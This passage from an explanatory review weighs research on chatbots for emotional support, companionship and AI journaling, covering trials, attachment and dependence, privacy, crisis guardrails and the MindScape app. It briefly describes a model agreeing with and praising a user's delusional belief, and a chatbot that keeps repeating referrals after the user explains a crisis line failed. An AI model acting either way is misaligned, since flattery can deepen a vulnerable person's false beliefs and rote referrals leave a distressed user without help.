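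The effects were small, with standardised differences in trend between 0.03 and 0.05. The difference in positive mood after six weeks is easier to interpret. App users scored a third of a standard deviation (0.33) higher, which would put the average user at about the 63rd percentile of the control group. Greater closeness to the community appears among the significant benefits in the abstract, but as a marginal effect in the results (p = 0.07).

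Six of about a dozen main outcomes were significant, all with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. Chance alone would produce fewer than one on average, so the overall pattern is probably not just luck. But the evidence for any single outcome is weak, and the outcomes overlap, since a student who feels they belong is also likely to feel less lonely.

A waiting list is also a weak comparison. Students with the app knew they were getting something meant to help, and this alone may have raised their ratings, as the researchers acknowledge. An app with the same exercises but no chatbot would have been a stricter test. In the trial of the exercise app *Bloom*, the group whose app had no chatbot improved about as much as the group with the AI coach.

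Three of the trial's six authors also had an interest in its result. Two work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and the third, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, advises the company and owns shares in it. Both corresponding authors are among these three. The other three authors led recruitment and data collection, and the team registered the trial in advance.

### When a chatbot takes the place of friends

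P27, a 22-year-old public health student in Capel and colleagues' study, created a virtual friend in the companion app Replika. She talked to it about her day and problems in her social circle. She had not wanted to burden her friends with these problems or seem to be gossiping, and she found Replika impartial and supportive. At times she forgot it was an AI. She realised she was texting her friends less when they started asking where she had been.

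P27 already had people she could talk to instead of Replika, whereas R1 would probably not have hired a triathlon coach instead of using ChatGPT. P27's account covers only one person over two weeks, and the tension among her friends could have led her both to talk to Replika and to text them less. She also noticed the change herself, which someone who had become dependent might not do.

Capel and colleagues point out that part of AI's appeal is that it is less complicated than a friend. If P27 complains to a friend about another friend, she has to consider whose side the listener will take and whether the other friend will hear about it. She doesn't have to consider this with Replika. But a friend who knows everyone involved might also tell her that she has misjudged the situation.

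### Heavy use of ChatGPT

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of emotionally engaged use, which they call affective use. For one of them, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of empathy, affection or support, and surveyed more than 4,000 users.

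The vast majority of conversations contained no such signs. Even among heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, only a small group had emotional conversations much of the time. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) found that these people were also more likely to agree with the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend." Any effect on such a small group, good or bad, would not show up in an average across all users.

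Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 people, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and whether the daily conversation was personal (such as what the user was most grateful for), non-personal (such as whether remote work makes companies more productive) or open-ended. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

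OpenAI's original summary reported that voice seemed better than text when people used it briefly, and that personal conversations went with more loneliness but less dependence. However, the paper's revised abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, so the early findings about voice and topic are not a sound basis for advice to users.

People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. This is only a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic but not how long people used ChatGPT. A lonely week may lead someone to talk to it for longer. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether they would have been less lonely without it. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at OpenAI.

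### Attachment and dependence

Talking to a chatbot about emotional matters every day for five weeks can make people feel more attached to it without making them more dependent on it, according to *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025). In summer 2024, the researchers asked 89 people to talk to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day about topics such as personal struggles, stress or difficult social situations, while another 60 used the internet and AI as they normally would. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which makes Copilot.

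Agreement with the statement "I feel attached to" the AI rose by 61% in the first group and 28% in the second. The difference of 33 percentage points has a wide interval, from 2 to 64. The percentages also make the increases look larger than they are because people started low. On a scale from 1 to 5, going from 1 to 2 is a 100% increase, but the person still disagrees. By the end, 36 of the 89 daily users (40%) agreed that they felt attached.

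A few people were strongly attached to ChatGPT. One participant wrote that it knew things about them that even close friends did not, and that it had made them feel smart and like a good person. This participant cried while saying goodbye to ChatGPT when the study ended.

Dependence did not rise more in one group than in the other. At the end of the study, about 15% of each group reported at least one symptom of dependence, such as withdrawal or loss of control (13 of the 89 daily users and 9 of the 60 others). Daily users were more likely to call AI a primary source of emotional support, but hardly anyone in either group said it had reduced their time with friends and family. The study was small, and about a quarter of participants dropped out, so it could have missed an effect that was modest or limited to a few people.

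This is difficult partly because researchers use these words in different ways. *Human-AI attachment* explains that in psychology, an attachment figure is someone a person turns to for comfort when upset, relies on for the security to explore the world, and misses painfully when separated. The participant who cried over ChatGPT fits some of this description. A person who ticks "agree" beside "I feel attached" may just mean that they like the product.

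Questionnaires about dependence have a similar problem. Many researchers adapt them from scales for social media or smartphone addiction. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some scales researchers develop themselves may confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence, which is reliance on a tool to get things done. A programmer who feels lost when ChatGPT is down may score highly without ever having discussed feelings with it. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* describes research that defines addiction to generative AI partly as excessive attachment, which makes addiction and attachment hard to tell apart.

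The amount of time people spend with a chatbot is not a good measure of how much they rely on it. Two people can each talk to one for an hour a day, one for fun and the other because they cannot calm down without it. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* makes this point and proposes that researchers ask what form the reliance takes.

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, reject the idea of a "ChatGPT addiction" because they see too little evidence that chatbot use harms people or impairs their daily lives. The quality of the research supports their caution. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reviewed 22 empirical studies on dependence and related topics and rated the evidence from 16 as weaker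 and from 6 as moderate. Yan selected and rated the studies alone, so another reviewer might have rated some of them differently.

This is a good reason not to diagnose heavy users with an addiction, but it does not show that dependence never happens. Even without a validated scale, P27's friends noticed that she had gone quiet.

### Does loneliness lead to chatbot use, or the reverse?

Loneliness and heavier chatbot use could be linked in two main ways. Lonely people may turn to chatbots because they have nobody else to talk to, which researchers call selection. Talking to chatbots may also make people lonelier, for example by taking up time they would have spent with others. Both can happen at once, and researchers can't separate them with a survey taken at a single point in time.

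Yutong Zhang and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon studied more than 1,000 users of Character.AI, a service where people design and talk to invented characters. Users who chatted more often and shared more personal information reported lower well-being, according to *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*. Those who had few people in their lives and used the service to make virtual friends had poor well-being, according to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026). People with few friends may well have felt bad before they opened the app, though the PhillyVoice headline suggests that the chatbots may be making users lonelier.

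In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months to see whether chatbot use or loneliness changed first. They found links in both directions, but on different measures. When people used chatbots more for social purposes, they later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

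The evidence for selection therefore comes from a better measure than the evidence for an effect, which rests on one question whose answer is likely to vary more from day to day. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. They suggest that easy but shallow conversations with AI may crowd out more rewarding ones with people, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Other changes in a person's life could also explain why loneliness rises after chatbot use. Someone who moves to a new city might start using a chatbot in the first month but not fully miss their old friends until the third.

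Randomised experiments can rule this out, and over short periods their results can be positive. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), people felt less lonely after 15 minutes with a friendly, empathetic chatbot, and the improvement was similar to that from talking to another person, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A chatbot that was helpful but not empathetic had a small effect, and one designed to be useless had none. The benefit also appeared when people had a conversation with an empathetic chatbot every day for a week.

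Feeling less lonely after a conversation doesn't necessarily make someone less lonely over time. In a two-week trial, students texted a chatbot, texted another student, or kept a journal. Only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students responded with empathy more often when texting a person. The researchers suggest that to feel less lonely, people need to give support as well as receive it, which a chatbot does not really let them do.

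In the largest trial, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a randomly chosen half of 12,365 French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The others carried on as usual. The conversation group became lonelier and less satisfied with life, had more symptoms of low mood and ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that they also spent less time in person with friends and family, even though they rated the conversations as enjoyable.

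Selection can't explain these differences. The extra dinners eaten alone also support the idea that AI replaces human contact, since they are a more concrete measure than a feeling. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely and met more people, which is consistent with the same idea. But a trial with more than 12,000 participants can detect very small differences, so the average effect per person may be slight.

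The result for Flourish seems to contradict this, since students with the app became less lonely than those without it, but the two trials asked people to do different things. Flourish users spent only a few minutes a week with the app, and it encouraged them to contact others. The French participants had a personal conversation every day with a tool of their choice, and their instructions didn't direct them to other people. Loneliness also fell among the students on the waiting list. That is a reason for caution about a New York pilot programme, mentioned by Osmonbekov, in which loneliness declined among nearly 1,000 older adults who talked to a chatbot.

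The French trial also does not show whether the AI itself caused the harm. Fréget told Osmonbekov that such conversations may in some cases reinforce grievances or prolong rumination (going over the same worries repeatedly). Writing about one's problems every day for a month might do the same without any AI. The control group did nothing comparable, so testing this would require another group that kept a diary or phoned a friend each day.

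## Talking through feelings: relief, privacy and acute distress

Some people write to a chatbot about a problem without wanting a solution. After an argument with her father, a woman may want to say how unfair it was or work out whether she is angry or hurt. Capel and colleagues have no separate category for such conversations, which overlap with advice seeking and mentorship. P9, the participant who had asked ChatGPT about her undiagnosed illness, said she could be more honest with the AI than with a psychologist. This explains why she found it easy to talk to, but doesn't show whether its replies helped her as much as a psychologist's would have.

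### How an emotional conversation might help

Part of the benefit may come before the chatbot replies. To write a message, a person has to put a vague bad mood into words, which psychologists call affect labelling. "I'm dreading Monday because I have to present the figures" is easier to deal with than general dread. Labelling a feeling does not require a reply, so writing in a notebook might work as well.

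A chatbot can also acknowledge the feeling, which psychologists call emotional validation. This differs from sycophancy because the chatbot can tell a man that it makes sense to be hurt by his brother's remark without agreeing that the brother meant to hurt him.

The chatbot can then help with cognitive reappraisal, which means looking for other meanings in an emotional situation and choosing one that makes the emotion less intense. Suppose a man learns that a newer colleague got the promotion he wanted, and concludes that his manager thinks he is bad at his job. A chatbot might point out that the new post involves budgets, which the colleague has handled for years, so the decision may have little to do with his own work. He still has no promotion, but he may be less angry. The new explanation also has to be true, or at least plausible. If the manager passed him over because of his age, a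 soothing explanation could keep him from making a justified complaint.

Language models are good at producing such explanations. In a project with 3,740 participants, *Exploring human and AI emotional support through reframing of negative situations*, by Li, Herderich and colleagues, compared GPT-4 with trained people. When both reappraised invented situations, outside raters judged GPT-4's versions to be better. The researchers then offered people incentives to test whether a lack of effort explained the difference. An earlier version of the paper, *Skill but not Effort Drive GPT Overperformance over Humans in Cognitive Reframing*, attributed GPT-4's advantage to skill rather than effort. But outside raters can only judge whether a reappraisal sounds good, and the person in the situation may know why it is wrong.

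Finally, a chatbot has no feelings to hurt and no opinion of the user that could affect them later, which might matter when someone is angry at work. *Managing Anger* (2026) cites research by Porat and Paluck with 3,852 participants, in which people typically saw employees who expressed anger as less competent and lower in status. The man who missed the promotion could therefore lose standing by complaining to a colleague, but not by complaining to ChatGPT.

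### What regular users report

*Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 270 adults about their experiences using ChatGPT for emotional or mental health support. The participants, recruited on Prolific in April 2024, lived in 29 countries, with 38% in South Africa and 14% in the UK. Their average age was 30, and just over a quarter had a diagnosed mental disorder.

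Many of these users wanted to reduce anxiety or low mood, or to cope with break-ups, grief and quarrels. Others wanted to check whether their reaction to something was normal, make a difficult decision, understand themselves better, or learn about a disorder and where to get treatment. Some only wanted company and a place to vent. A 29-year-old woman turned to ChatGPT after a break-up because she felt guilty about how much she had already talked to her friends about it.

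Many participants felt relieved, calmer or cared for. A 20-year-old man whose father had died said he opened up more because he didn't feel like a burden. Others were embarrassed, including a 23-year-old woman who "felt like a loser" for talking to something that was not sentient. Those who were disappointed mostly found the replies cold, generic or repetitive, and some participants felt more alone afterwards because the empathy seemed fake.

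The ratings were much more positive than these comments might suggest. Of the participants, 37% rated ChatGPT "very helpful", 36% "helpful" and 26% "a little helpful", and only one person rated it not helpful at all. But the scale had three favourable options and one neutral one, so nobody could answer that ChatGPT had made them feel worse. Luo and colleagues also excluded people who had used it for support only once or twice, which would leave out anyone who found it useless and quickly gave up.

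Most of the 270 participants had also experienced therapy, 123 in the past and 34 at the time. Luo and colleagues suggest that many users deliberately chose to talk to a machine, perhaps because they trusted it more or considered it more objective, which fits P9's remark.

The phrase "emotional sanctuary" comes from a smaller study with more detail about individual users. *It happened to be the perfect thing* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024), published in *npj Mental Health Research*, reports interviews with 19 people aged 17 to 60 in eight countries. Most used Pi, Inflection's chatbot for friendly conversation, and several used ChatGPT. A majority described their chatbot as patient, kind, non-judgmental, always available and expecting nothing in return. A 17-year-old in China sometimes cried hard during the conversations and felt liberated after a few months.

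Most said the conversations had improved their lives. A 44-year-old American called the experience "life changing" after a series of losses. Another American, aged 60, said the conversations had made him less inhibited with other people and helped him to start therapy. His conversations seem to have led to more human contact, unlike P27's with Replika.

Chatbots also failed some of the people interviewed. A 27-year-old man who had tried more than 50 times found that the chatbot didn't help when his emotions were most intense. He complained that chatbots "always jump to the solution", and others also received advice before they felt heard. A 24-year-old woman said it did not work when she was too upset to know what to ask for. A friend could take the lead at such a moment, but these chatbots mostly waited for the user to do so.

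Dolan (2025), in *Generative AI chatbots like ChatGPT can act as an "emotional sanctuary"*, reports that the researchers recruited unpaid participants on sites such as Reddit and LinkedIn. Participants had to have had at least three meaningful conversations with a chatbot about their mental health, each lasting 20 minutes or more, so they are likely to be enthusiasts. The interviews are good evidence of what a helpful conversation feels like to them, but not of how many users have one.

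### Comfort from chatbots and from people

*AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (University of Manchester, 2026) reports on five studies with 1,233 participants, published in the journal *Emotion* in July 2026. The researchers used everyday situations, such as missing out on a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. They compared supportive messages from ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with messages that other participants had written.

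For anger and fear, participants found the AI's messages more supportive than the human ones, and the AI's messages made them feel more positive, for example calmer or happier. For sadness, the AI and human messages worked equally well.

When the researchers looked for the reason, they found that practical suggestions affected how helpful a message was, whether they came from a person or an AI. Adding or removing a sentence that acknowledged the person's feelings made no difference. Belén López-Pérez, one of the researchers, said a person might typically suggest a walk or a cup of tea, whereas a chatbot tends to add a breathing technique or a specific way to reframe a thought.

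*A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, which appears to be an earlier version of the same work, describes four of the studies. In the largest, with 309 people, AI messages improved participants' emotions more than human messages did. Another study, with 188 people, found that specific, practical suggestions were a key reason for the AI's advantage. This might also explain why the AI had no advantage for sadness. Someone afraid of an interview can slow their breathing and rehearse an answer, but someone whose friend has moved away may have no practical step to take.

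These results are weaker evidence about friends than the university's headline suggests. The human helpers were study participants who wrote messages about standard situations. They were not therapists and did not know the recipient, so they could not mention the last time something similar happened or offer to come round. Sarah Walker of Durham University, another of the researchers, made a similar point: "We don't just suggest the walk, we go on it."

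The university also reports no follow-up, so the effect may not have lasted beyond the questionnaire. In the UK trial of advice from GPT-4o, differences in well-being found just after the conversation had disappeared two to three weeks later.

The experiments tested what makes a single message helpful, so they don't show when a chatbot should offer advice in a longer conversation. This may be why their finding about practical suggestions seems to conflict with the interviews, where users complained about getting suggestions too early. Someone who reads about an untidy house in an experiment has no long story to tell and may be ready for a suggestion straight away, while someone whose housemate has ignored them for six months may need to explain this first.

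### Whether it matters that the comfort comes from AI

The researchers did not tell participants in the July experiments who had written the messages. Many participants guessed correctly, and where the AI's messages did better, guessing correctly did not seem to reduce the benefit. Results differ in studies that label messages as coming from a person or an AI.

In nine experiments with more than 6,200 participants, researchers gave everyone a supportive message from an AI model but told half of them that a person had written it, according to The Independent (Uganda)'s *People prefer human over AI in emotional talk*. Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human* reports that those who believed this rated the messages as more empathetic and had more positive feelings. The Scimex headline overstates the result, because a message labelled as AI can be less comforting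 and still give some comfort.

Labelling a message as AI-written makes it feel less empathetic, even when the words are good. In a 2024 study described by ScienceBlog, people felt more heard after an AI's message than after a human one, but less heard when they believed a message came from AI. Some also felt uneasy when they learned an empathetic reply came from a machine. Springer Nature Communities' *Do people want empathy from AI?* calls this loss of felt empathy an "empathic penalty".

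Euro Security's *Comforting words from AI are often better received* describes a study in *Communications Psychology* in which participants consistently said they would rather receive empathy from a person. But when they didn't know who had written the messages, they found those from AI more comforting than those from humans, including people who comfort others for a living.

Models may write these responses well because they have learned a formula. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues identified ten tactics that people and models use to express empathy, such as validating a feeling or paraphrasing what someone said. They argue that models consistently combine these tactics into a template that readers like. The psychologist Mark Thornton compares this to the wisdom of the crowd, in which the average of many guesses is often better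 than most individual guesses. A model trained on many consoling messages can produce something close to the best of what people usually write, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*.

A template is an advantage in an experiment where each person reads one or two messages. Someone who reads the same kind of paraphrase every evening may tire of it, and repetitive answers were among the complaints in Luo and colleagues' survey.

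Sympathy from a friend also shows that the friend has given up time and cares what happens next, while the same words from a chatbot don't, which could explain why the label matters so much. In everyday use, people know that ChatGPT is an AI, so tests that hide the source probably overestimate how comforting it is. But the label experiments assigned people to a source, and people who choose a chatbot because it isn't human, as P9 seems to have done, may mind the label less or even prefer it.

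Some designers try to reduce the penalty. UCLA Anderson Review's *AI Chatbots That Lead With Empathy Can Help Manage Workplace Anger* reports that people's distrust of AI with emotional issues held back early workplace anger-management tools, but that this resistance fell when the AI acknowledged their feelings before suggesting a reappraisal. Acknowledgement made no difference in the July experiments, but both findings can be true. Many participants in those experiments guessed which messages came from AI, but the messages were not labelled, so participants may have felt less resistance for acknowledgement to reduce.

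### Privacy as the price of disclosure

Confiding in another person usually brings the two closer because the listener shares something in return. A chatbot has no private life to share. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), citing Yutong Zhang's study of Character.AI users, argues that confiding in an AI companion therefore has the opposite effect and makes people feel worse. But people who feel worse also have more to confide, so the link between confiding and low well-being does not show that confiding is the cause.

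The loss of privacy is more certain. P9 could be honest because no person was listening, but her messages still went to a company. P29 felt vulnerable after telling ChatGPT about his negative feelings because a company had received his messages too. A psychologist would have had a professional duty to keep what he said confidential, except in cases such as serious danger to someone.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both analysed users' chats, for studies of emotional use and personal guidance respectively. They used automatic classifiers, so staff did not have to read each conversation. This will reassure some users, but others will object to a company being able to sort their conversations by how emotional they are.

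A conversation does not get legal protection just because it resembles therapy. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers health care providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them, but it generally does not cover what a person tells a consumer chatbot. EU data protection law gives health information special protection whoever collects it, although a company can still process it on certain grounds, such as the user's explicit consent. How long a company stores a chat and whether it uses the chat for training depend on the product, account type and settings, which can change.

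Users may not know any of this. *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that people misunderstand how the law protects what they tell general-purpose chatbots. The paper's experiment shows how easily a company can influence such beliefs. The researchers asked 768 students to imagine that their university had introduced a chatbot for stress, sleep and similar problems. Half were also told that the chatbot would collect little personal information, protect mental health data and explain how it used that data.

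Reading the assurance raised the students' rating of how well the chatbot protected their privacy by 0.91 standard deviations. The average student who read it would have given a higher rating than about 82% of those who did not. This is unsurprising, since the students had no other information. But the chatbot did not exist, so they could judge only the promise of protection, which a company with poor safeguards could also make.

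Users who keep sensitive facts out of their messages are more likely to receive the generic answers that disappointed people in studies by Capel and colleagues and by Luo and colleagues. According to Leiden University (2026), people in the Netherlands and France are more sceptical of emotional support from AI than people in the US and UK, and the researcher Plaza del Arco says Europeans tend to be more careful with personal information.

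People can often leave out identifying details without making the answer worse. Someone who wants help with anger at a manager may need to say that the manager criticised them in front of clients, but they don't need to name anyone or the company. This is harder with a rare illness or an unusual family history, because the relevant facts may identify the person. Conversations about feelings also usually mention someone else, such as a partner who drinks or a friend who has had an abortion, and that person has not agreed to share anything.

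### When self-care is no longer enough

Zhang and colleagues write that people need professional help when distress is severe, persistent or risky, or when it stops them from functioning. A bad week at work usually meets none of these criteria. A person who has hardly got out of bed for a month meets at least two, even if talking to a chatbot brings some relief every night. Someone who is thinking about suicide or cannot keep themselves safe needs a crisis line, emergency services or another person straight away.

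A chatbot can be easy to talk to because confiding in it worries nobody, but this can be dangerous when someone is in acute distress. One 22-year-old woman in Luo and colleagues' survey vented to ChatGPT when she felt depressed or suicidal and could not tell anyone in her life without worrying them. A worried friend might have stayed with her or called for help. If she tells only the chatbot, nobody who could come to her knows that she is in danger.

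A text chatbot also has only the user's words to work from. Stuff's *The danger of confusing AI mental health support* (2026) points out that a chatbot cannot see a client's hand tighten around a tissue or hear their voice change when they mention a name, and that it cannot take ethical responsibility for the relationship. People often play down how bad things are, and a therapist can notice when someone says "I'm fine" but doesn't look it.

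Developers use guardrails to try to reduce the danger. These detect signs of a crisis and respond with a warning or a referral to professional help. But most of the people Siddals and colleagues interviewed said that guardrails had disrupted their conversations. An 18-year-old said that being turned away after showing strong emotion felt like losing the "last chance to talk to people". A 25-year-old learned to avoid whatever might trigger a warning, which would make the system less likely to recognise a real crisis.

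A 24-year-old woman in the Czech Republic told her chatbot that she was depressed, and it advised her to speak to a professional. She said she had already called the local crisis line and it had not helped. The chatbot kept repeating that it was only an AI and not as good as a person. The referral was reasonable the first time, but repeating it after her answer gave her nothing new. The chatbot could have asked what had gone wrong with the call, whether she was safe that night and who else she could contact, while still encouraging her to seek help.

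Siddals told Dolan that the only distressing experiences in the study were those in which guardrails left people feeling rejected. This is a good reason to improve how chatbots make referrals, but not to remove the referrals, since nineteen volunteers who mostly liked their chatbots are unlikely to include anyone seriously harmed when a chatbot failed to recognise a crisis. Luo and colleagues heard similar complaints about "cold" referrals and suggest that users attribute the coldness to the AI because they can't tell a guardrail from the rest of the conversation.

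Comfort can also do harm when a person is losing touch with reality. A man who has barely slept for four days might write that his neighbours are sending him messages through the lights in their windows. A reply can acknowledge that this must be frightening and urge him to contact a doctor or someone he trusts today. If it praises him for noticing the pattern, it strengthens the false belief. A model's tendency to agree with users is more dangerous here than when someone asks about a quarrel with a friend. A long conversation may make it worse, since a model that has accepted a claim early tends to stay consistent with what it has already written.

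It is difficult to say how often such harm occurs. The UK trial of GPT-4o deliberately avoided severe distress. News reports and court cases can show that serious harm is possible, but not how common it is among the many people who use chatbots. Questionnaires are not much better. The 2026 scoping review of mental health harms found that some may not distinguish emotional dependence from ordinary reliance on a useful tool.

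Comfort from a chatbot is different from treatment, even when nobody is in danger. In cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking therapy, the therapist fits exercises to each person's problem to help them change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, reports that psychology researchers scored a chatbot's sessions on a scale for human therapists and found that it showed remarkable empathy but had difficulty adapting the techniques to each person. A 48-year-old Swiss man told Siddals and colleagues that his chatbot suggested things to try but, unlike a coach, never arranged to check a week later whether he had tried them.

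A clear warning may help people recognise these limits. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, students who read that the chatbot was no substitute for diagnosis, therapy or crisis care were much more aware of its limits than those who didn't. Students with greater awareness were also more willing to seek professional help, but this is only a correlation. All the students were calm and only imagining a chatbot as they filled in a survey. The people who felt rejected by guardrails had read similar words at a much worse moment, so a warning at the start might work better than one that first appears in a crisis.

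### Users who have no affordable alternative

Many people cannot choose a therapist over a chatbot. Siddals and colleagues cite estimates that only 23% of people with depression receive adequate treatment in high-income countries, and 3% in low- and middle-income countries. One of their participants, a 28-year-old in China, lived in an area with few therapists and could not afford them. For him, it is more useful to know whether a chatbot is better than nothing than whether a good therapist would be better than a chatbot.

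*Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *JAMA Network Open* in which a conversational AI program helped reduce both kinds of symptoms. But results from a program that researchers chose for a mental health study may not apply to whichever chatbot a person has on their phone. In the French trial, people who had a daily personal conversation with an AI tool of their choice ended up with more symptoms of low mood than those who carried on as usual. A lack of therapists makes it more important to find out which tools help, because the people who depend on these tools have the least chance of getting other help if a tool fails.

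The argument from access also applies to only some users. Researchers at Leiden University expected AI to make support more accessible to everyone, but found that people with higher incomes were more likely to use and trust it. They suggest that these people adopt new technology earlier and have better digital skills. A free chatbot still requires a phone, an internet connection and some confidence in writing about one's feelings, often in a language the model handles well.

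For people who could get treatment but have not yet tried, a chatbot may be most useful as a way to reach it. Stuff mentions that AI may help people find words for a feeling or practise asking for help. The 60-year-old man in the interviews used Pi to prepare for his therapy sessions and arrived with a clearer idea of what he wanted to discuss. A 29-year-old woman in Luo and colleagues' survey asked ChatGPT what causes depression and which nearby institutions could help with it. She could check any address it gave her by phone.

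## Journals and guided reflection in writing

People usually write a journal for themselves. A woman who cannot tell whether she is angry or hurt after an argument with her father could work it out in a notebook. An AI journal can give her a question to start from, the next sentence or a comment on what she has written. Other tools turn entries into pictures or music. Capel and colleagues classed journal writing as therapeutic self-expression, in which the person is the expert rather than the AI.

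### What the writing is supposed to do

In studies of expressive writing, people write about stressful, traumatic or emotional experiences, often in several short sessions. The quality of the text doesn't matter. Putting an experience into words is supposed to help people name their emotions, put events in order and work out what they mean. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled analysis that found small but reliable benefits for psychological and physical health, though results varied between studies and participants. Writing about good things, such as what one is grateful for, also has a small benefit on average.

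The source of this benefit matters for AI journals. If people benefit from the effort of finding their own words, a model that supplies the words could remove the part that helps. But if the benefit comes from seeing an event differently, a good suggestion might help them do that sooner.

Writing about a problem can also make it worse. Suppose a man snapped at his sister at a party and writes every night that he always ruins things. He is ruminating, because he dwells on his distress without moving towards a solution. If he reflected on the party instead, he might notice that he had come straight from a twelve-hour shift, wonder how his remark sounded to her and decide to ring her. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Negative Cycles*, describe rumination as a risk factor for depression and anxiety that also helps sustain them. A journal that brings someone back to the same painful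 subject every evening could encourage either rumination or reflection.

### Before writing: questions based on phone data

Many people who want to keep a journal don't know what to write. MindScape, an app developed at Dartmouth College in the US, bases each evening's question on what the user's phone recorded that day. Nepal, Pillai and colleagues (2024), in *MindScape Study*, tested it with 20 students for eight weeks. It works as follows:

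1. The phone records movement, sleep, calls, text messages, screen time, nearby conversations and location. A map of the campus lets the app recognise places such as dining halls and gyms.
2. The app summarises these data in text and, on weekdays, compares them with the student's average over the past 30 days.
3. GPT-4 receives the summary without identifying details. It also receives the week of term, the student's mood and the student's ranking of four topics: social life, sleep, digital habits and fitness.
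4. Two hours before the student's usual bedtime, the app sends a notification. The student says how the day went, does a one-minute breathing exercise, and then sees the question and writes or records an answer.

If a student reports a low mood, the app prompts GPT-4 to generate questions about gratitude or self-compassion. This may interrupt rumination, but it also steers the entry toward those topics before the student starts writing. A student whose grandmother has just died, for example, may not want to write about gratitude.

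After six weeks, positive mood scores rose by 7% and negative mood scores fell by 11%. Mindfulness and self-reflection also improved. Scores on a short screening questionnaire for anxiety and depression fell by about a quarter of a point each week.

The study had no control group, so the improvement could have come from the breathing exercise, the time of term or writing regularly about anything. Nepal and colleagues call the study exploratory. They also measured more than 20 outcomes, and two of the improvements they describe as significant, in loneliness (p = 0.07) and insight (p = 0.10), miss the usual threshold of 0.05. But students' ratings of warmth and trust in their relationships fell by 13% (p = 0.04), which the abstract doesn't mention.

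For the last two weeks, the app asked everyone the same open question, which began "What's on your mind today?" Entries averaged about 44 words in both phases. Students wrote more about other people when the questions were based on phone data, and used more words about feelings when the question was open (about 8% of all words, compared with 6%). One student found it easier to decide what to write when given a specific question but added, "I don't know if I access my feelings in the same way". Students wrote less often in the second phase, about 3.6 entries a week each compared with 4.4, but they may have been losing interest, since everyone had the two phases in the same order.

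Of the 20 students, 17 said the tailored questions at least sometimes made them reflect more deeply than general ones. But 11 (55%) reported no change in their daily habits. The paper's discussion contradicts this result by stating that the same 55% reported moderate changes. *Not All Nudges Land* (2026), a later analysis of the MindScape data, identified entries in which students said they intended to change something and used the phone data to check what they did next. For text messaging, these statements were associated with later improvement, but only in a small set of entries.

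### How a wrong guess gets into the question

GPT-4's only information about a student's day was the app's summary, so it could base a question on a mistake in the summary. One student complained that the app treated an unusually large number of spam calls as real phone conversations.

As a hypothetical example of this error, suppose a student's phone logs 14 calls in a day instead of the usual three, but the student speaks to nobody. The summary describes calls as far above average. GPT-4 has no information about who was calling, so it writes a question about how all that contact with other people felt.

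The app asked another student about being in a dorm when they were somewhere else. The students had little chance to correct such errors. They could give the app's short daytime messages a thumbs down, but the app did not use these ratings or the journal entries to write later questions, so a student who wrote "those were all spam calls" could get the same kind of question the next evening.

*Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 papers, uses MindScape as an example of how errors build up when software turns sensor data into text for a model. Even accurate data would not solve the whole problem. *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that behaviour is only indirectly related to emotion, so researchers often have to ask people how they felt. A phone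 would record much the same data whether a day at home was lonely or a welcome rest.

A student can dismiss a mistaken question, but *AutoLife* (2024) uses phone data to write the entire entry. Its instructions to the model include a sample entry about someone at a library who is "likely reading and researching", though a real user might have gone there to get away from a flatmate. A model then removes any subjective comments. The finished entry covers where the user went and what they probably did, but not how they felt about it.

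### During writing: suggested sentences or questions

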